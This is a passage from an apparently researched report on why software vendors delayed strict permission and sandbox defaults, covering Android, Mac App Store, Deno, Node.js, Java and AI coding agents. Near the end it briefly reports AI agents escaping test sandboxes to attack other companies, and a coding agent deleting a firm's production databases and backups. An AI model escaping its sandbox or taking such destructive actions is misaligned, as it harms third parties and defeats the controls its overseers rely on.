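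In a 2019 working paper, Mayya and Viswanathan inferred that the delays were strategic, largely by ruling out cost and lack of demand. They didn't observe any developer's reasons directly, and they assumed that developers of popular apps could afford the work. Apps with many permissions also have more code to change, which could explain some delays. But delays were more likely when the permissions weren't essential to the app, and an app should still work with little trouble if a user refuses a permission it doesn't need. This pattern fits the explanation that developers wanted to keep the data better than the explanation that they feared breaking the app.

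Apps whose developers waited lost downloads and user ratings, and frequent updates under the old rules made up for only part of the loss. According to NYU Stern's *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, the store's ranking system made these apps less visible, and users increasingly noticed that they couldn't refuse permissions.

Malware authors used the same option. Cunningham (2019), who worked on Android security at Google, reported that over 95% of the spyware Google detected outside its store targeted Android 5.1 or earlier to avoid runtime permissions. Google had kept the old behaviour so that legitimate apps wouldn't break, but any app could get it by declaring that it targeted an old version.

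### Google Play sets a minimum target

In December 2017, Google (2017) announced that its store would require new apps and updates to target a recent version of Android, and that the minimum would rise every year. From November 2018, every update had to target at least Android 8.0, which meant accepting runtime permissions. Apps that received no updates could stay in the store unchanged, whereas Mozilla's cutoff for old Firefox add-ons had disabled all of them, including abandoned ones.

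Cunningham says that more than 150,000 apps added support for runtime permissions during 2018. That is just under a tenth of the 1.6 million apps that *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) counted in the store two years earlier. The requirement was announced before 2018, so it probably caused much of the change, but some developers would have switched anyway. The figure excludes apps that switched after 2018.

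In 2019 Google said that Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, would warn users who installed a new app that targeted an old version of Android, whether or not the app came from Google's own store. Major Chinese app stores, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent, planned to require apps to target Android 8.0 that year. Since Android 10, users have also seen a warning when they first open an app that targets Android 5.1 or earlier.

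Google now restricts abandoned apps too. Since 31 August 2026, new apps and updates for phones have had to target Android 16. Existing apps that target Android 14 or earlier are no longer available to new users whose phones run a newer version of Android than the app targets. Developers can request an extension to 1 November, and private apps for a single organization are exempt.

Android still turns some protections on or off depending on which version an app targets. *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (2026) found seven such security-related changes on its test device. Three were disabled for every app, and four applied only to apps that targeted the version after Android 16. One phone-status service checked permissions only for apps that targeted Android 12 or later, so an attacker could avoid the check by declaring Android 9 as the target.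 Google Play would now reject a new app with that target, but an attacker could still distribute it elsewhere.

### Scoped storage and its opt-out

Android phones have a shared storage area for photos, downloads and documents. For years, an app with the storage permission could read all of it, including files from other apps. In 2019 Google introduced scoped storage, which gives each app its own folder and limits its access to shared files. For example, an app needs permission to read other apps' photos, and it can open their documents only if the user selects them in a system file picker.

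Google first planned to apply scoped storage in Android 10 to all newly installed apps, even those targeting older Android versions. According to Android Police (2019), only apps installed before a certain beta would have had a compatibility mode. 9to5Google's *Scoped Storage will be optional, beginning with Android Q Beta 3* reports that many apps didn't work properly in the beta, partly because of the new restriction.

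Suppose Nadia uses an old scanner app that saves PDFs in a shared folder called `Scans`, and she then emails them or copies them to her computer. Under Google's first plan, if she had installed the app on a new Android 10 phone, other apps couldn't have opened its scans, and she couldn't have copied them over a USB cable. The app also couldn't have found files she put in the usual shared folders. CommonsWare's *The Death of External Storage* (2019), a post by a publisher of Android programming guides, warned that many unmaintained apps would become useless.

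On 25 April 2019, Google postponed the scoped storage requirement after developers asked for more time. *Android Q Scoped Storage* (Sharkey and Grubb, 2019) said that apps targeting Android 9 or earlier would see no change by default, but that the next major release would impose scoped storage on all apps, whatever their target. CommonsWare welcomed the delay, which gave developers about 15 months to adapt instead of three, but called the plan for the next release "ridiculous" unless Google fixed the problems with old apps.

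Google didn't carry out that plan in full. Android Police (2020) quotes the company as saying it made a "conscious effort" to keep changes in Android 11 optional where possible. Whether scoped storage applied to an app depended on the phone's Android version, the version the app targeted and whether the app had opted out (Zebra, *Scoped Storage with Enterprise Applications*).

| App's target | Phone runs | App sets the opt-out | Scoped storage applies |
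|---|---|---|---|
| Android 10 | Android 10 or 11 | Yes | No |
| Android 10 | Android 10 or 11 | No | Yes |
| Android 11 | Android 10 | Yes | No |
| Android 11 | Android 10 | No | Yes |
| Android 11 | Android 11 | Yes or no | Yes |

The store's minimum target version then set a deadline for the opt-out. New apps had to target Android 11 from August 2021 and updates from November 2021, according to Zebra. An app still under development therefore kept the old access about two years longer than Google had first planned. An app that received no updates could keep it even longer.

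Google used some of that time to remove obstacles. Many apps rely on libraries that open a photo or video by its file path, which the first version of scoped storage made difficult. Android 11 restored file-path access for media, as Google's *Storage updates in Android 11* explains. The scanner's developer would still have to move users' old PDFs to a permitted folder before raising the target, because the app might not be able to reach them afterwards.

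### Apps whose job is to read every file

A file manager can't work if it can access only its own files. Android 11 added a permission for such apps called all files access, and Google Play restricts which apps may request it. Google's *Use of All files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* lists eligible apps, including file managers, backup programs, virus scanners, document managers, search tools, encryption tools and apps that move data to a new phone.

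The developer has to show that the app's main purpose depends on the permission and explain why narrower access isn't enough. An app that only lets the user pick a file or browse photos doesn't qualify. Google can remove an app that doesn't qualify from the store, but Google may grant a temporary exception when no workable alternative exists.

Claude Code's exemptions also let particular programs keep wide access, but the developer running the agent chooses which ones. On Android, Google has to approve the app before the user gets a choice. This protects users who would grant any permission, but an unusual legitimate app that doesn't fit Google's list may lose functions that its users would allow.

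### The Mac App Store's three postponements

Apple originally intended every app in the Mac App Store to run in a sandbox when the store opened in early 2011, according to AppleInsider's *Apple extends Mac App Store sandboxing restriction deadline to June 1*. It moved the requirement to November 2011, then to 1 March 2012, and finally to 1 June.

A sandboxed Mac app can freely use only its own container, a private set of folders. It can open another file if the user selects that file in the system's file dialog or drags it into the app. Chrome's browser kernel similarly gives a renderer the one file its user picks. For other kinds of access, the app needs an entitlement, a permission the developer declares in advance.

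Apple said the last extension would give developers time to use new entitlements in Mac OS X 10.7.3 and new programming functions, according to the notice reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps* (2012). Developers could hardly have met the earlier deadlines using permissions that didn't exist yet, so part of this delay came from an unfinished sandbox. Engadget's *Apple* (2012) also mentions developers' complaints about bugs.

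After the June 1 deadline, developers could still submit bug fixes for existing apps without sandboxing them, and Apple invited developers with technical problems to contact it, according to iClarified's *Apple Extends Mac App Store Sandboxing Deadline to June 1st* (2012).

Apple also offered temporary exceptions, which are entries in an app's settings that give it more access than the sandbox normally allows. For example, an app could ask to read any file or to control a specific program. The developer had to justify each exception every time Apple reviewed the app. Apple said it would eventually withdraw the exceptions but didn't say when, so a developer who relied on one couldn't know whether a permanent replacement would exist by then.

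### Sourcetree leaves the store

Sourcetree, made by the software company Atlassian, is a graphical program for using git and similar tools. In February 2012, Atlassian announced that it would stop submitting Sourcetree updates to the Mac App Store because the sandbox would remove too many of the program's functions.

Sourcetree normally read the user's SSH keys and git settings from the home folder. In the sandbox it would see only its container, so users would have to import their keys and repeat any later changes by hand. It couldn't open a project folder in the Terminal without a temporary exception, because that required Apple Events. Users could no longer type or paste the path of a folder. Each time Sourcetree restarted, it would also lose access to most of the projects in its list. (Coding agents' sandboxes later ran into the same trouble with SSH keys and Apple Events.)

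Apple fixed some of these problems while Atlassian was deciding. Mac OS X 10.7.3 let a sandboxed app stop processes it had started, which Sourcetree needed for its Cancel button. Just after Atlassian published its post, Apple documented a way to regain access to files after a restart. Atlassian said this didn't change its decision yet, but that it might reconsider if Apple kept improving the sandbox.

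Atlassian offered new versions of Sourcetree from its own website. It still signed them with its Apple developer certificate, so it expected them to run under the default settings of the next version of Mac OS X. Apple's rule had ended Sourcetree's updates through the store, but the program remained unsandboxed and kept its functions and its full access to the user's files.

### What it cost to leave

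Android users could install apps from outside Google's store, but Google Play was the largest Android marketplace and the only official one. Outside China, where other stores dominated, a developer who left Google Play would probably have lost most potential customers. Users who installed the app from elsewhere could see a Play Protect warning if it targeted an old version of Android. Most developers stood to lose less by raising the target than by leaving.

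Many Mac customers had long been used to buying programs directly from developers. Atlassian gave its updates away, so it had less to lose than a company that depended on store sales. It still valued the store as a way to reach users and said it had agonized over the decision for months.

Google's control of distribution helps explain why its deadline changed so many apps, but not the deadline's timing. Google already ran the dominant store in 2015 and still let developers avoid runtime permissions for three years. Mayya and Viswanathan contrast this with Apple, which applied a similar privacy change to all apps on the latest iPhone software in 2012. They attribute Google's grace period to the variety of Android devices. Google also wanted old apps to keep working, and during those years it chose not to require developers to adapt them.

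Developers had reason to object to a store owner with this much power. Atlassian had appealed several times when Apple reviewers rejected behaviour that earlier reviewers had accepted. It won every time, but each appeal could delay an update. Google's rules let phone makers and network operators request all files access for "critical services", in addition to the grounds open to all developers.

The store owner also sets deadlines for work that other companies pay for. *Target Operating System Version for Apps under Android Fragmentation* uses a game-theoretic model to examine who gains when developers raise the Android version their apps target. In the model, competition pushes some developers to update even though they earn less afterwards, and the platform often profits from the mix of versions at developers' expense. Sometimes an outdated target benefits both the platform and developers.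 The model covers only profits, so it can't show whether better protection for users justifies the cost. But it gives developers a reason to distrust a store owner who says every new minimum target is in their interest.

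## Deno, Node.js and Java: permissions in programming-language runtimes

Google and Apple could refuse an app that ignored a new restriction. A programming language's maintainers rarely have that power, because anyone can publish code for it. But they control the runtime, the program that runs the code and carries out its requests to open files or use the network, so they can check those requests.

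Node.js, which dates from 2009 and runs JavaScript outside the browser, originally made no such checks. A Node.js program had inherited access, and so did every package it loaded, a package being a bundle of reusable code, usually from npm's public registry. Ryan Dahl, a co-founder of Node.js, released Deno 1.0 in 2020 as a second attempt, with that access turned off.

### One script and two commands

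Suppose Omar has a script that reads a price list from a folder called `data` and downloads exchange rates from `api.example.com`. If he starts it in Deno without any flags, it can't reach files, the network, environment variables or other programs. Deno pauses at each request and asks him, or returns an error if nobody is at a terminal to answer. Omar can also grant the access in advance:

```sh
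deno run --allow-read=./data --allow-net=api.example.com prices.ts
```

Or he can grant everything:

```sh
deno run -A prices.ts
```

Suppose the script uses a package for formatting dates, and a malicious update to that package tries to read Omar's SSH key. With the first command, Deno stops the package and prompts Omar for permission. With the second, the package reads the key and can send it anywhere, just as it could in Node.js.

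Even the narrow command gives the date package all the access that the script has. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, all code on the same thread (one line of execution within a program) has the same permissions, so the package could send the price list to `api.example.com`. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) found that many npm packages in Node.js applications only do simple computations, which need no access at all. The system it describes gives each package separate permissions. In Deno, Omar would have to move the date package to a separate worker thread with fewer permissions, which is a lot of work for a package that formats dates.

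### How npm packages came to Deno

Deno could start with strict permissions by default because no existing programs depended on it, but that also meant there was little code to run on it. When Deno reached version 1.0 in May 2020, its developers warned of "a frustrating lack of compatibility with existing JavaScript tooling". Most npm packages didn't work, and the compatibility layer for them was far from complete.

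By August 2022, many Deno users were glad to be rid of Node.js's old interfaces, while others wanted an easier way to use npm packages. The project set out to make 80–90% of npm packages work within three months. That November, Deno 1.28 made npm support stable and advertised 1.3 million new modules, a figure that counted every module users could import, whether or not anyone had tested it. Some packages still failed because they relied on installation scripts or on the files of a typical Node.js project.

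Deno 1.31 added support for `package.json`, the file that lists a Node.js project's packages, and stabilized support for native add-ons, packages that contain compiled machine code. Deno 2, released on 9 October 2024, could run many existing Node.js projects. Deno's developers said that "rewriting the entire JavaScript ecosystem isn't practical" and gave as examples large libraries such as the AWS SDK, which programs use to control Amazon's cloud services.

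Deno kept its permission checks on for npm code, and it doesn't run a package's installation script unless the user names that package. It could support npm without giving up its safe default because a compatibility layer can imitate Node.js's functions and still check each request.

But the project relaxed the default for one command, `dx`, which it introduced in Deno 2.6 in December 2025. Like Node.js's `npx`, `dx` downloads a command-line tool and runs it. Unless the user passes a permission flag, `dx` grants the tool full access. It prompts the user before downloading the package and, if the user agrees, also runs the installation scripts. The full access is probably for convenience, since such tools often create projects or start builds, which would otherwise trigger repeated permission prompts. Yet in 2022 the project had demonstrated how to run such a tool with only two permissions,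 for reading files and environment variables.

### Native code and child processes

Some packages need access that Deno can't limit. Deno checks requests made by JavaScript, but a native add-on, which is compiled code, can call the operating system directly. The npm packages for DuckDB, a database, and Polars, a data analysis library, both use native add-ons. Once a user lets a script load an add-on, the add-on can do anything the user's account can do, whatever other permissions the user set.

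The checks don't apply to child processes either. If Omar allows the script to start git, git runs with his full access. Deno recommends naming the permitted program, as in `--allow-run=git`, instead of allowing all programs. This offers limited protection, because the script chooses git's arguments and git can run other commands. A script that may start Deno itself can start a second copy with `-A`. If a script can write to the folder that contains a permitted program, it can replace that program with its own.

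Deno's permission checks don't depend on the operating system, so its developers avoided the problems OpenAI had on Windows, but the restrictions don't apply outside the runtime. The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code don't have this gap, because the operating system enforces them. For untrusted code, Deno's documentation recommends adding an operating-system sandbox or a virtual machine.

Some programs also need so many permissions that listing them achieves little. A test suite might read environment variables, start a web server, launch other programs and download files. Its developer could set a flag for each, but permission to launch other programs already undoes most of the protection.

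### How often developers grant everything

There is some evidence about what package developers recommend, but much less about what users do. In *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, AlHamdan and Staicu (2025) examined all 5,400 packages on deno.land, then Deno's main registry. They searched each package's main documentation file for permission flags and its code for calls to functions that need permission.

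| Permission | Packages whose documentation grants it broadly | Packages whose documentation limits it | Packages whose own code appears to need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | 409 | 36 | 1,491 |
| Write files | 246 | 30 | 1,031 |
| Use the network | 385 | 29 | 237 |
| Read environment variables | 177 | 18 | 574 |
| Start other programs | 148 | 12 | 532 |

Of the 1,123 packages that documented any permissions, only 53 (about 5%) used a narrow one, such as access to a single file. For another 33 (about 3%), the developers told users to grant every permission. Most developers therefore chose something in between, such as permission to read any file but not to start programs.

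The counts from the code are less reliable. More packages documented network access than appeared to need it, probably because the search looked for Deno's own functions and missed `fetch`, the standard way to make a web request. AlHamdan and Staicu also report that about 2,700 packages had dependencies that start other programs, and nearly the same number had dependencies that read files, write files or use the network. The similar numbers suggest that one widely shared library accounts for most of these results. Many packages may never call the code in that library that performs these operations.

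Giving a Deno program file access without limiting it to particular files is riskier than it looks. AlHamdan and Staicu showed that a program with permission to read any file can get environment variables from the operating system's files, even without the separate permission for them. A program that can write anywhere can change a start-up script, which later runs outside Deno.

Packages written for Deno may differ from npm packages. The researchers also didn't survey users. *Secure by Default* (Theobald, 2026), an article from their research centre, says many developers grant overly broad permissions for convenience, but gives no figure. The share of users who run Deno with `-A` is therefore unknown.

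AlHamdan and Staicu blame the command line, where a careful user might have to type dozens of permissions each time. Since September 2025, Deno has let developers save named sets of permissions in a project's settings file and apply them with the `-P` flag. This makes a narrow set almost as easy to use as `-A`, which grants all permissions, although developers still have to work out which permissions to include.

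### An optional seat belt for Node.js

Adopting Deno's default would have broken most existing Node.js programs. In the original code proposal, Node.js developers said their permission system was not a sandbox, should preferably break nothing, and should have little or no effect on speed when off. Those conditions more or less ruled out turning it on for everyone.

Node.js added its permission system as an experiment in version 20, in April 2023, and the project designated it stable in version 22.13.0, in January 2025. A user has to turn it on by starting the program with `--permission`. Node.js then blocks file access, child processes, worker threads and native add-ons unless other flags allow them. Newer versions also restrict network access.

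Node.js's *Permissions* documentation for version 26.5.1 calls the permission system a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from changing files by accident, and says it does not protect against malicious code. The version 24 documentation lists several gaps. A program can follow a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, out of its permitted folder. (AlHamdan and Staicu found the same weakness in Deno.) The system does not check access to files that are already open, and some start-up options read files before the checks begin. Turning the system on also breaks some features, such as loading extensions into Node.js's built-in SQLite database.

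Omar could use these flags to keep a buggy script from deleting his photographs, but he shouldn't rely on them against the malicious date package. By default, Node.js gives the script full access, whereas `deno run` prompts him before granting access.

### Java's Security Manager

Java had a permission system, the Security Manager, for almost three decades. It dates from the first release in 1996, when browsers ran small Java programs called applets from websites and had to keep them away from the visitor's files. It was off by default for programs that people started themselves, including those on servers.

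JEP 411, the 2021 proposal to retire Java's Security Manager, argued that few people used it for such programs. Applets had meanwhile disappeared as browsers dropped plug-ins. Java had a working mechanism all along, so a missing operating-system feature was not the obstacle in this case. JEP 411 attributed much of the low use to how hard the Security Manager was to use.

Suppose a company turned on the Security Manager for an invoicing program that uses a PDF library, and the library needed to read a font file. Java checked all the code in the chain of calls, so both the invoicing program and the library needed permission to read the font. The library's developer could tell Java to check only the library's permissions, but then had to make sure no caller could misuse the library to read other files. Most library developers never did this work, nor did they list the permissions their code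 needed. The company's easiest solution was to grant `AllPermission`, Java's equivalent of `-A`.

Even if the company only wanted to keep the program off the network, it had to list every other permission the program used. Deno is more flexible because a user can grant a broad permission and then exclude part of it.

AlHamdan and Staicu recommend that Deno give different parts of a program different permissions, as Ferreira and colleagues' system does for npm packages. Java's Security Manager already did this, which was a large part of what made it difficult. A package that only formats dates would be easy to restrict because it needs no access. Packages that open files or connections on behalf of other code, like the PDF library, would cause the same difficulty as in Java.

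The Security Manager also created work for Java's maintainers, even though most users left it off. According to JEP 486, the later proposal to disable it, more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges to work under it. The maintainers had to keep all this code correct and consider permissions whenever they added a feature.

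Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal in September 2021, and Java 24 permanently disabled it in March 2025. If a user tries to turn it on at start-up, Java stops with an error, so nobody runs a program they wrongly believe is restricted. Java has kept the Security Manager's programming interface for now, which lets old libraries that refer to it keep working.

### Projects that relied on the Security Manager

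Elasticsearch, a search engine, runs plugins inside its own process and used the Security Manager to restrict them. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, let attackers run code on many Java servers. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, said the Security Manager protected recent versions from such attacks.

JEP 411 recommends containers and operating-system sandboxes instead. These can limit what Elasticsearch as a whole can access but, as with OpenClaw, they can't restrict plugins separately from the program that loads them.

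Other projects used the Security Manager for a single job. The NetBeans programming tool, for example, used it to keep plugins from calling `System.exit`, which would have shut down the whole program. JEP 486 includes sample code that blocks this call without the Security Manager.

Elasticsearch's experience is good evidence that the Security Manager could work for a team willing to write detailed permissions. It doesn't resolve the maintainers' complaint that very few teams did so, while every Java release required work to support the feature. Elastic has since built its own replacement, which adds permission checks to Java's library methods. A smaller project that can't do the same has to move its plugins into separate processes or let them run with the host program's full access.

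## What caused the delays and what ended them

The delay in Java ended when its maintainers removed the permission system, which had been optional for almost three decades. Most of the other delays ended with a stricter rule or were still continuing in November 2026.

| Case | What broke | Who bore the cost | Vendor's response | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Docker, Go tools, database clients | Developers, who set up exemptions or go without | Exemptions, reruns outside, off by default | Since October 2025 | Not ended |
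| Codex on Windows | Unmodified tools didn't fit Windows' own sandboxes | Windows users, who chose between prompts and full access | Postponed, then allowed wide reads | From September 2025 or earlier until that winter | OpenAI built its own sandbox |
| Local MCP servers in Cowork | Servers that use databases and programs on the computer | Users and administrators, who must judge each server | Exempted the whole category | Still in force | Not ended |
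| OpenClaw | Skills that need the network, a password or Node.js | Users, who do the setup or go without | Off by default, plugins always exempt | Since November 2025 | Not ended |
| Chrome plug-ins | Flash, Java, Silverlight | Users at risk from plug-in flaws, later plug-in makers | Exemption | Nearly 4 years for Flash on Windows, 7 for NPAPI | A port to a new interface, then a removal date |
| Firefox add-ons | Add-ons that reached into web pages | Users who waited, developers who rewrote | Compatibility layer and postponement | 2009 to 2016 with a pause; old add-ons until 2017 | Staged release, then a cutoff |
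| Windows UAC | Programs that wrote to protected folders | Users, through prompts | Compatibility layer | From 2007 | Developers updated programs one by one |
| Windows Administrator protection | Programs that Microsoft hasn't named | Users, who stay on UAC | Postponed, off by default | 10 months between rollouts | Rollout resumed, default unchanged |
| Android runtime permissions | Apps that couldn't handle a refusal | Users of those apps | Old rules for old apps | 3 years | The store's minimum target version |
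| Android scoped storage | Apps that share files | Users, then developers | Postponed, with an opt-out | About 2 years | The minimum target, plus restored file paths |
| Mac App Store sandbox | Apps such as Sourcetree | Developers | Moved the November 2011 deadline twice | About 7 months past that deadline | A final deadline and new entitlements; Sourcetree left |
| Deno | Most npm packages | Early users | Let tools break, then a compatibility layer | 2.5 years to stable npm support | The compatibility layer |
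| Node.js permissions | Most existing programs, if on by default | Users, who keep full access | Off by default | Since 2023 | Not ended |
| Java Security Manager | Libraries without permission lists | Companies and Java's maintainers | Off by default for ordinary programs | 1996 to 2025 | Removal |

Each duration covers the whole delay, including the parts that compatibility didn't cause. Each case is known for a conflict with old code, so the cases can't show how often vendors ship a strict runtime without trouble.

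The vendors behind Chrome, Firefox, Android and the Mac App Store controlled what the browser would load or the store would accept, and each brought in a stricter rule by setting a deadline. OpenAI and Deno instead did the engineering themselves. Where vendors made the restriction optional and set no deadline, it has mostly stayed optional.

Users usually bear the risk while a delay lasts, and outside developers would have to do much of the work to end it. The vendor chooses the default but bears only part of the risk and does only part of the work.

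### When a strict default pays for the vendor

Suppose the vendor of a coding agent is deciding whether to turn on a strict sandbox for everyone. Ignoring engineering costs, this pays when

$$s \cdot r \cdot p \cdot L > b \cdot V$$

On the left, $p$ is the yearly chance of an incident per user, $L$ is the loss it causes, $r$ is the share of that loss the sandbox prevents, and $s$ is the share of the loss the vendor bears. On the right, $b$ is the share of users who leave because their tools break, and $V$ is the yearly revenue per user.

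In an invented example, there is a 1% chance of a $5,000 loss, a sandbox prevents 80% of that loss, and a subscription costs $240 a year.

| Vendor's share of the loss | Users who leave | Loss the vendor avoids, per user | Revenue it gives up, per user | Does the strict default pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | $40 | $24 | Yes |
| 20% | 10% | $8 | $24 | No |
| 20% | 2% | $8 | $4.80 | Yes |

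The sandbox is equally effective in all three rows. A vendor that bears a fifth of the loss turns the sandbox on only if fewer than about 3.3% of users would leave. Fixing a few widely used tools could therefore change the vendor's decision even if the law and the danger stayed the same.

The calculation for society as a whole includes the work users lose to broken tools but leaves out revenue that moves to a rival, since society doesn't lose that revenue. If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, 40 minutes of extra trouble a year cancels the $40 of prevented loss. The break-even point for each user who stays is still 40 minutes if 10% of users switch to a rival with no sandbox, because those who switch lose its protection but also avoid the extra trouble. If the sandbox takes only ten minutes a year from each user who stays, society gains from it, but a vendor in the second row would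 still leave it off.

$L$ should also include harm to people who never installed the agent. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Nobody reported damage, but the incidents gave vendors reason to raise their estimates of $p$ and $L$, and probably of $s$ too, because the victim of such an attack can trace it to the company that ran the agent. With the invented numbers, the risk would have to more than triple before the vendor in the second row changed its mind.

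These incidents happened in the developers' own tests, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent harms someone on an ordinary laptop. They also cast doubt on $r$. In the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agent found an unpatched way out of its sandbox, according to Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*. As agents become more capable, vendors can assume less protection from a sandbox that was good enough for clumsy mistakes.

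### Rival explanations

Missing operating-system mechanisms explain the Codex delay on Windows well, but not Claude Code's default on a Mac or what happened to Java's Security Manager.

Even on Windows, this explanation overlaps with compatibility. Wiesen describes the work as "balancing compatibility with agentic workloads against real enforcement". *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a new Linux sandbox for agents, similarly argues that Linux has the building blocks but that the ready-made options suit agents poorly. gVisor, for example, isolates a program better by putting a second kernel between it and the real one, but some programs stop working and build tools run slower. Windows and Linux both lack a way to confine programs that nobody has adapted. Vendors would need one much less if developers could easily adapt their tools.

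Haste is a good explanation for how a product starts. It fits OpenClaw, which one person built as a proof of concept. It also fits a poll of security leaders by the security consultancy Tevora. Two in five said their company puts AI innovation ahead of security, and only 16% said security comes first (Hinton, 2026, *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*). Tevora sells security services, so it gains from this finding. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four vendors' platforms for building AI products and finds that only OpenAI's includes a ready-made sandbox for agents, while the other three leave customers to build their own.

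But haste should explain less of the delay as a product ages. Microsoft has had almost two decades to work on User Account Control (UAC), and Anthropic spent a year refining the detailed settings of Claude Code's sandbox but still left it off by default.

Dislike of prompts has led vendors both to add protections and to loosen them. Anthropic built a sandbox, while Microsoft let its own programs skip UAC's prompts. OpenAI has published rules from its own use of Codex that let common, harmless commands, such as listing pull requests with `gh`, run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI says this lets Codex move quickly through routine work. But `gh` also needs the network, which the sandbox blocks by default, so without the rule an engineer would get a prompt or an error. A vendor would write the same exemption whether it wanted to avoid prompts or to keep `gh` working.

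Weak liability means a low $s$, which would make every vendor slower to impose restrictions, so it can't easily explain why Codex has its sandbox on by default and Claude Code doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, presumably under much the same law.

Some developers don't trust the available sandboxes. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines how four experienced programmers describe their work with agents. One calls running agents in a sandbox the only credible answer to prompt injection, but hasn't seen convincing enough documentation to trust the sandboxes built into the agents. Better documentation and outside testing could persuade such a developer without changes to any tool.

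### Telling compatibility from an excuse

Mozilla first turned on separate processes for people without add-ons, because nothing of theirs would break. An agent vendor could do the same by turning the sandbox on for projects that use none of the tools known to fail in it. Claude Code could check a project on a Mac for Docker files, database clients and the affected Go tools, and turn the sandbox on if it finds none. The check would miss some dependencies, but the vendor could fall back to asking the user. If a vendor leaves the sandbox off even for these projects, compatibility is a poor explanation for that decision.

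A randomized trial would measure $b$ directly. The vendor would turn the sandbox on for half of its new users, then compare how many users in each half stay, how many tasks they finish, and how many commands run outside the sandbox. If both halves stay at the same rate, the fear of losing customers was unfounded. The trial should run long enough for users to need a database.

How a vendor handles an exemption over time also helps show whether compatibility is the real reason for it. If it is, the vendor should be able to name the function that fails, limit the exemption to that function, and withdraw it once the tool works. Exemptions for a vendor's own code, such as Microsoft's for its Windows components and Google's for its Talk plug-in, deserve the most suspicion because the vendor doesn't have to wait for outside developers.

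### Four remedies

A compatibility layer lowers $b$ by keeping tools working inside the boundary. It works best when old programs use a well-defined set of functions, as most npm packages do and Firefox's old add-ons did not. A layer can also stay in use too long, because developers whose programs still work have no reason to update them.

Versioned rules apply each new restriction only to programs written after it was introduced. Android's target versions let Google tighten the rules without breaking every old app at once, but spyware makers could declare an old target version to get the old rules. Versioned rules therefore need a minimum target version that rises over time.

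For agents, versioned rules would suit plugins and MCP servers, since a runtime can read a version number from their settings before it starts them. The runtime could run a server written for the 2026 rules in a container and give an older one a warning and a grace period. Shell commands are harder because a script the agent just wrote has no publisher to declare a version.

Deadlines ended more of the delays in the table than any other remedy did, but only where the vendor could enforce them. Google could enforce its deadline by removing NPAPI from Chrome. Anthropic can't remove Docker from a customer's project, though it could announce a date after which Claude Code stops starting unconfined MCP servers. A deadline also requires a working replacement. Apple postponed its deadline partly because developers were still waiting for the permissions they needed. If only one vendor sets a deadline,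 its users can move to a rival, so $b$ stays high unless the rivals do the same.

Procurement requirements give vendors a reason to drop a lenient default, because a vendor that keeps one loses the contract. They work even when the vendor bears none of the loss that the default causes. The US government already sets procurement requirements for language models. In a notice to its contracting staff, the Department of Energy (2026) explains how to apply a rule that requires agencies to include terms on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in new language model contracts. That rule doesn't cover sandboxing, but a similar clause could.

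A contract that asked only for "a sandbox" would accept one that is off by default and lets failed commands be rerun outside it. A more precise contract could require the three controls that NVIDIA's security team treats as mandatory: blocking network connections except to known-good destinations, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking all changes to the agent's configuration files. The buyer could also require that the agent stop if its sandbox can't start, and that the vendor list every exemption. The buyer would then have to deal with the resulting problems with its own tools, much as administrators do under Claude Code's strict settings.

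### What buyers and insurers ask for

Published evidence from government agencies and insurers does not show a requirement to sandbox agents, although private contracts may contain one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. It also tells them to consider what the agent has to integrate with and "apply isolation where possible". A company whose tools fail in a sandbox can follow this sensible advice and still run them outside one. Because the document is only guidance, there is also no penalty for ignoring it.

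Insurers now ask companies about their AI usage rules, inventories of AI systems and ways of evaluating risk, Jeremiah Sahlberg of Tevora told Hinton. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that, according to the cyber risk analysis company CyberCube, insurers are watching whether agents have only the access they need and whether safeguards apply before agents act. *Agentic IT impacting cyber insurance*, a blog post by the software vendor Virima, goes further and lists sandboxing among the controls a company should document for its insurer. This is weak evidence that insurers require sandboxing, because the post is marketing and only recommends documenting it.

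In other areas, insurers typically require multi-factor logins, endpoint detection software and backups that nobody can alter, and they may dispute a claim if the customer didn't follow the agreed policies, according to TechTarget's *6 things to check in your cyber insurance policy fine print*. The endpoint requirement could discourage strong isolation. A company's endpoint software can't inspect the programs inside Cowork's virtual machine, so the company might find it easier to satisfy its insurer with an unconfined agent.

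To make sandboxing a condition of cover, insurers would need evidence that sandboxes reduce claims, but they have little data on losses from agents. Claims Journal reports that insurers are mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into effect. These accounts may describe different products. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that insurers are adding exclusions to general and management liability policies, while leading cyber insurers are adding explicit AI cover, often with low limits.

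Exclusions could increase demand for sandboxes, because a company that can't insure a loss has more reason to prevent it. But they don't specify which control to buy, and a sandbox wouldn't prevent every loss. Infosecurity Magazine describes a coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026, using an access token with too many permissions. A sandbox that allowed the connection and the token would have allowed the deletion. A cyber policy might not pay for such a loss, because the agent used valid credentials and nobody broke in.

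PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that insurers may start to base coverage and premiums on permission controls, human approval and monitoring. If they do, vendors would have a reason to tighten their defaults.

### Open-ended tools and cheaper porting

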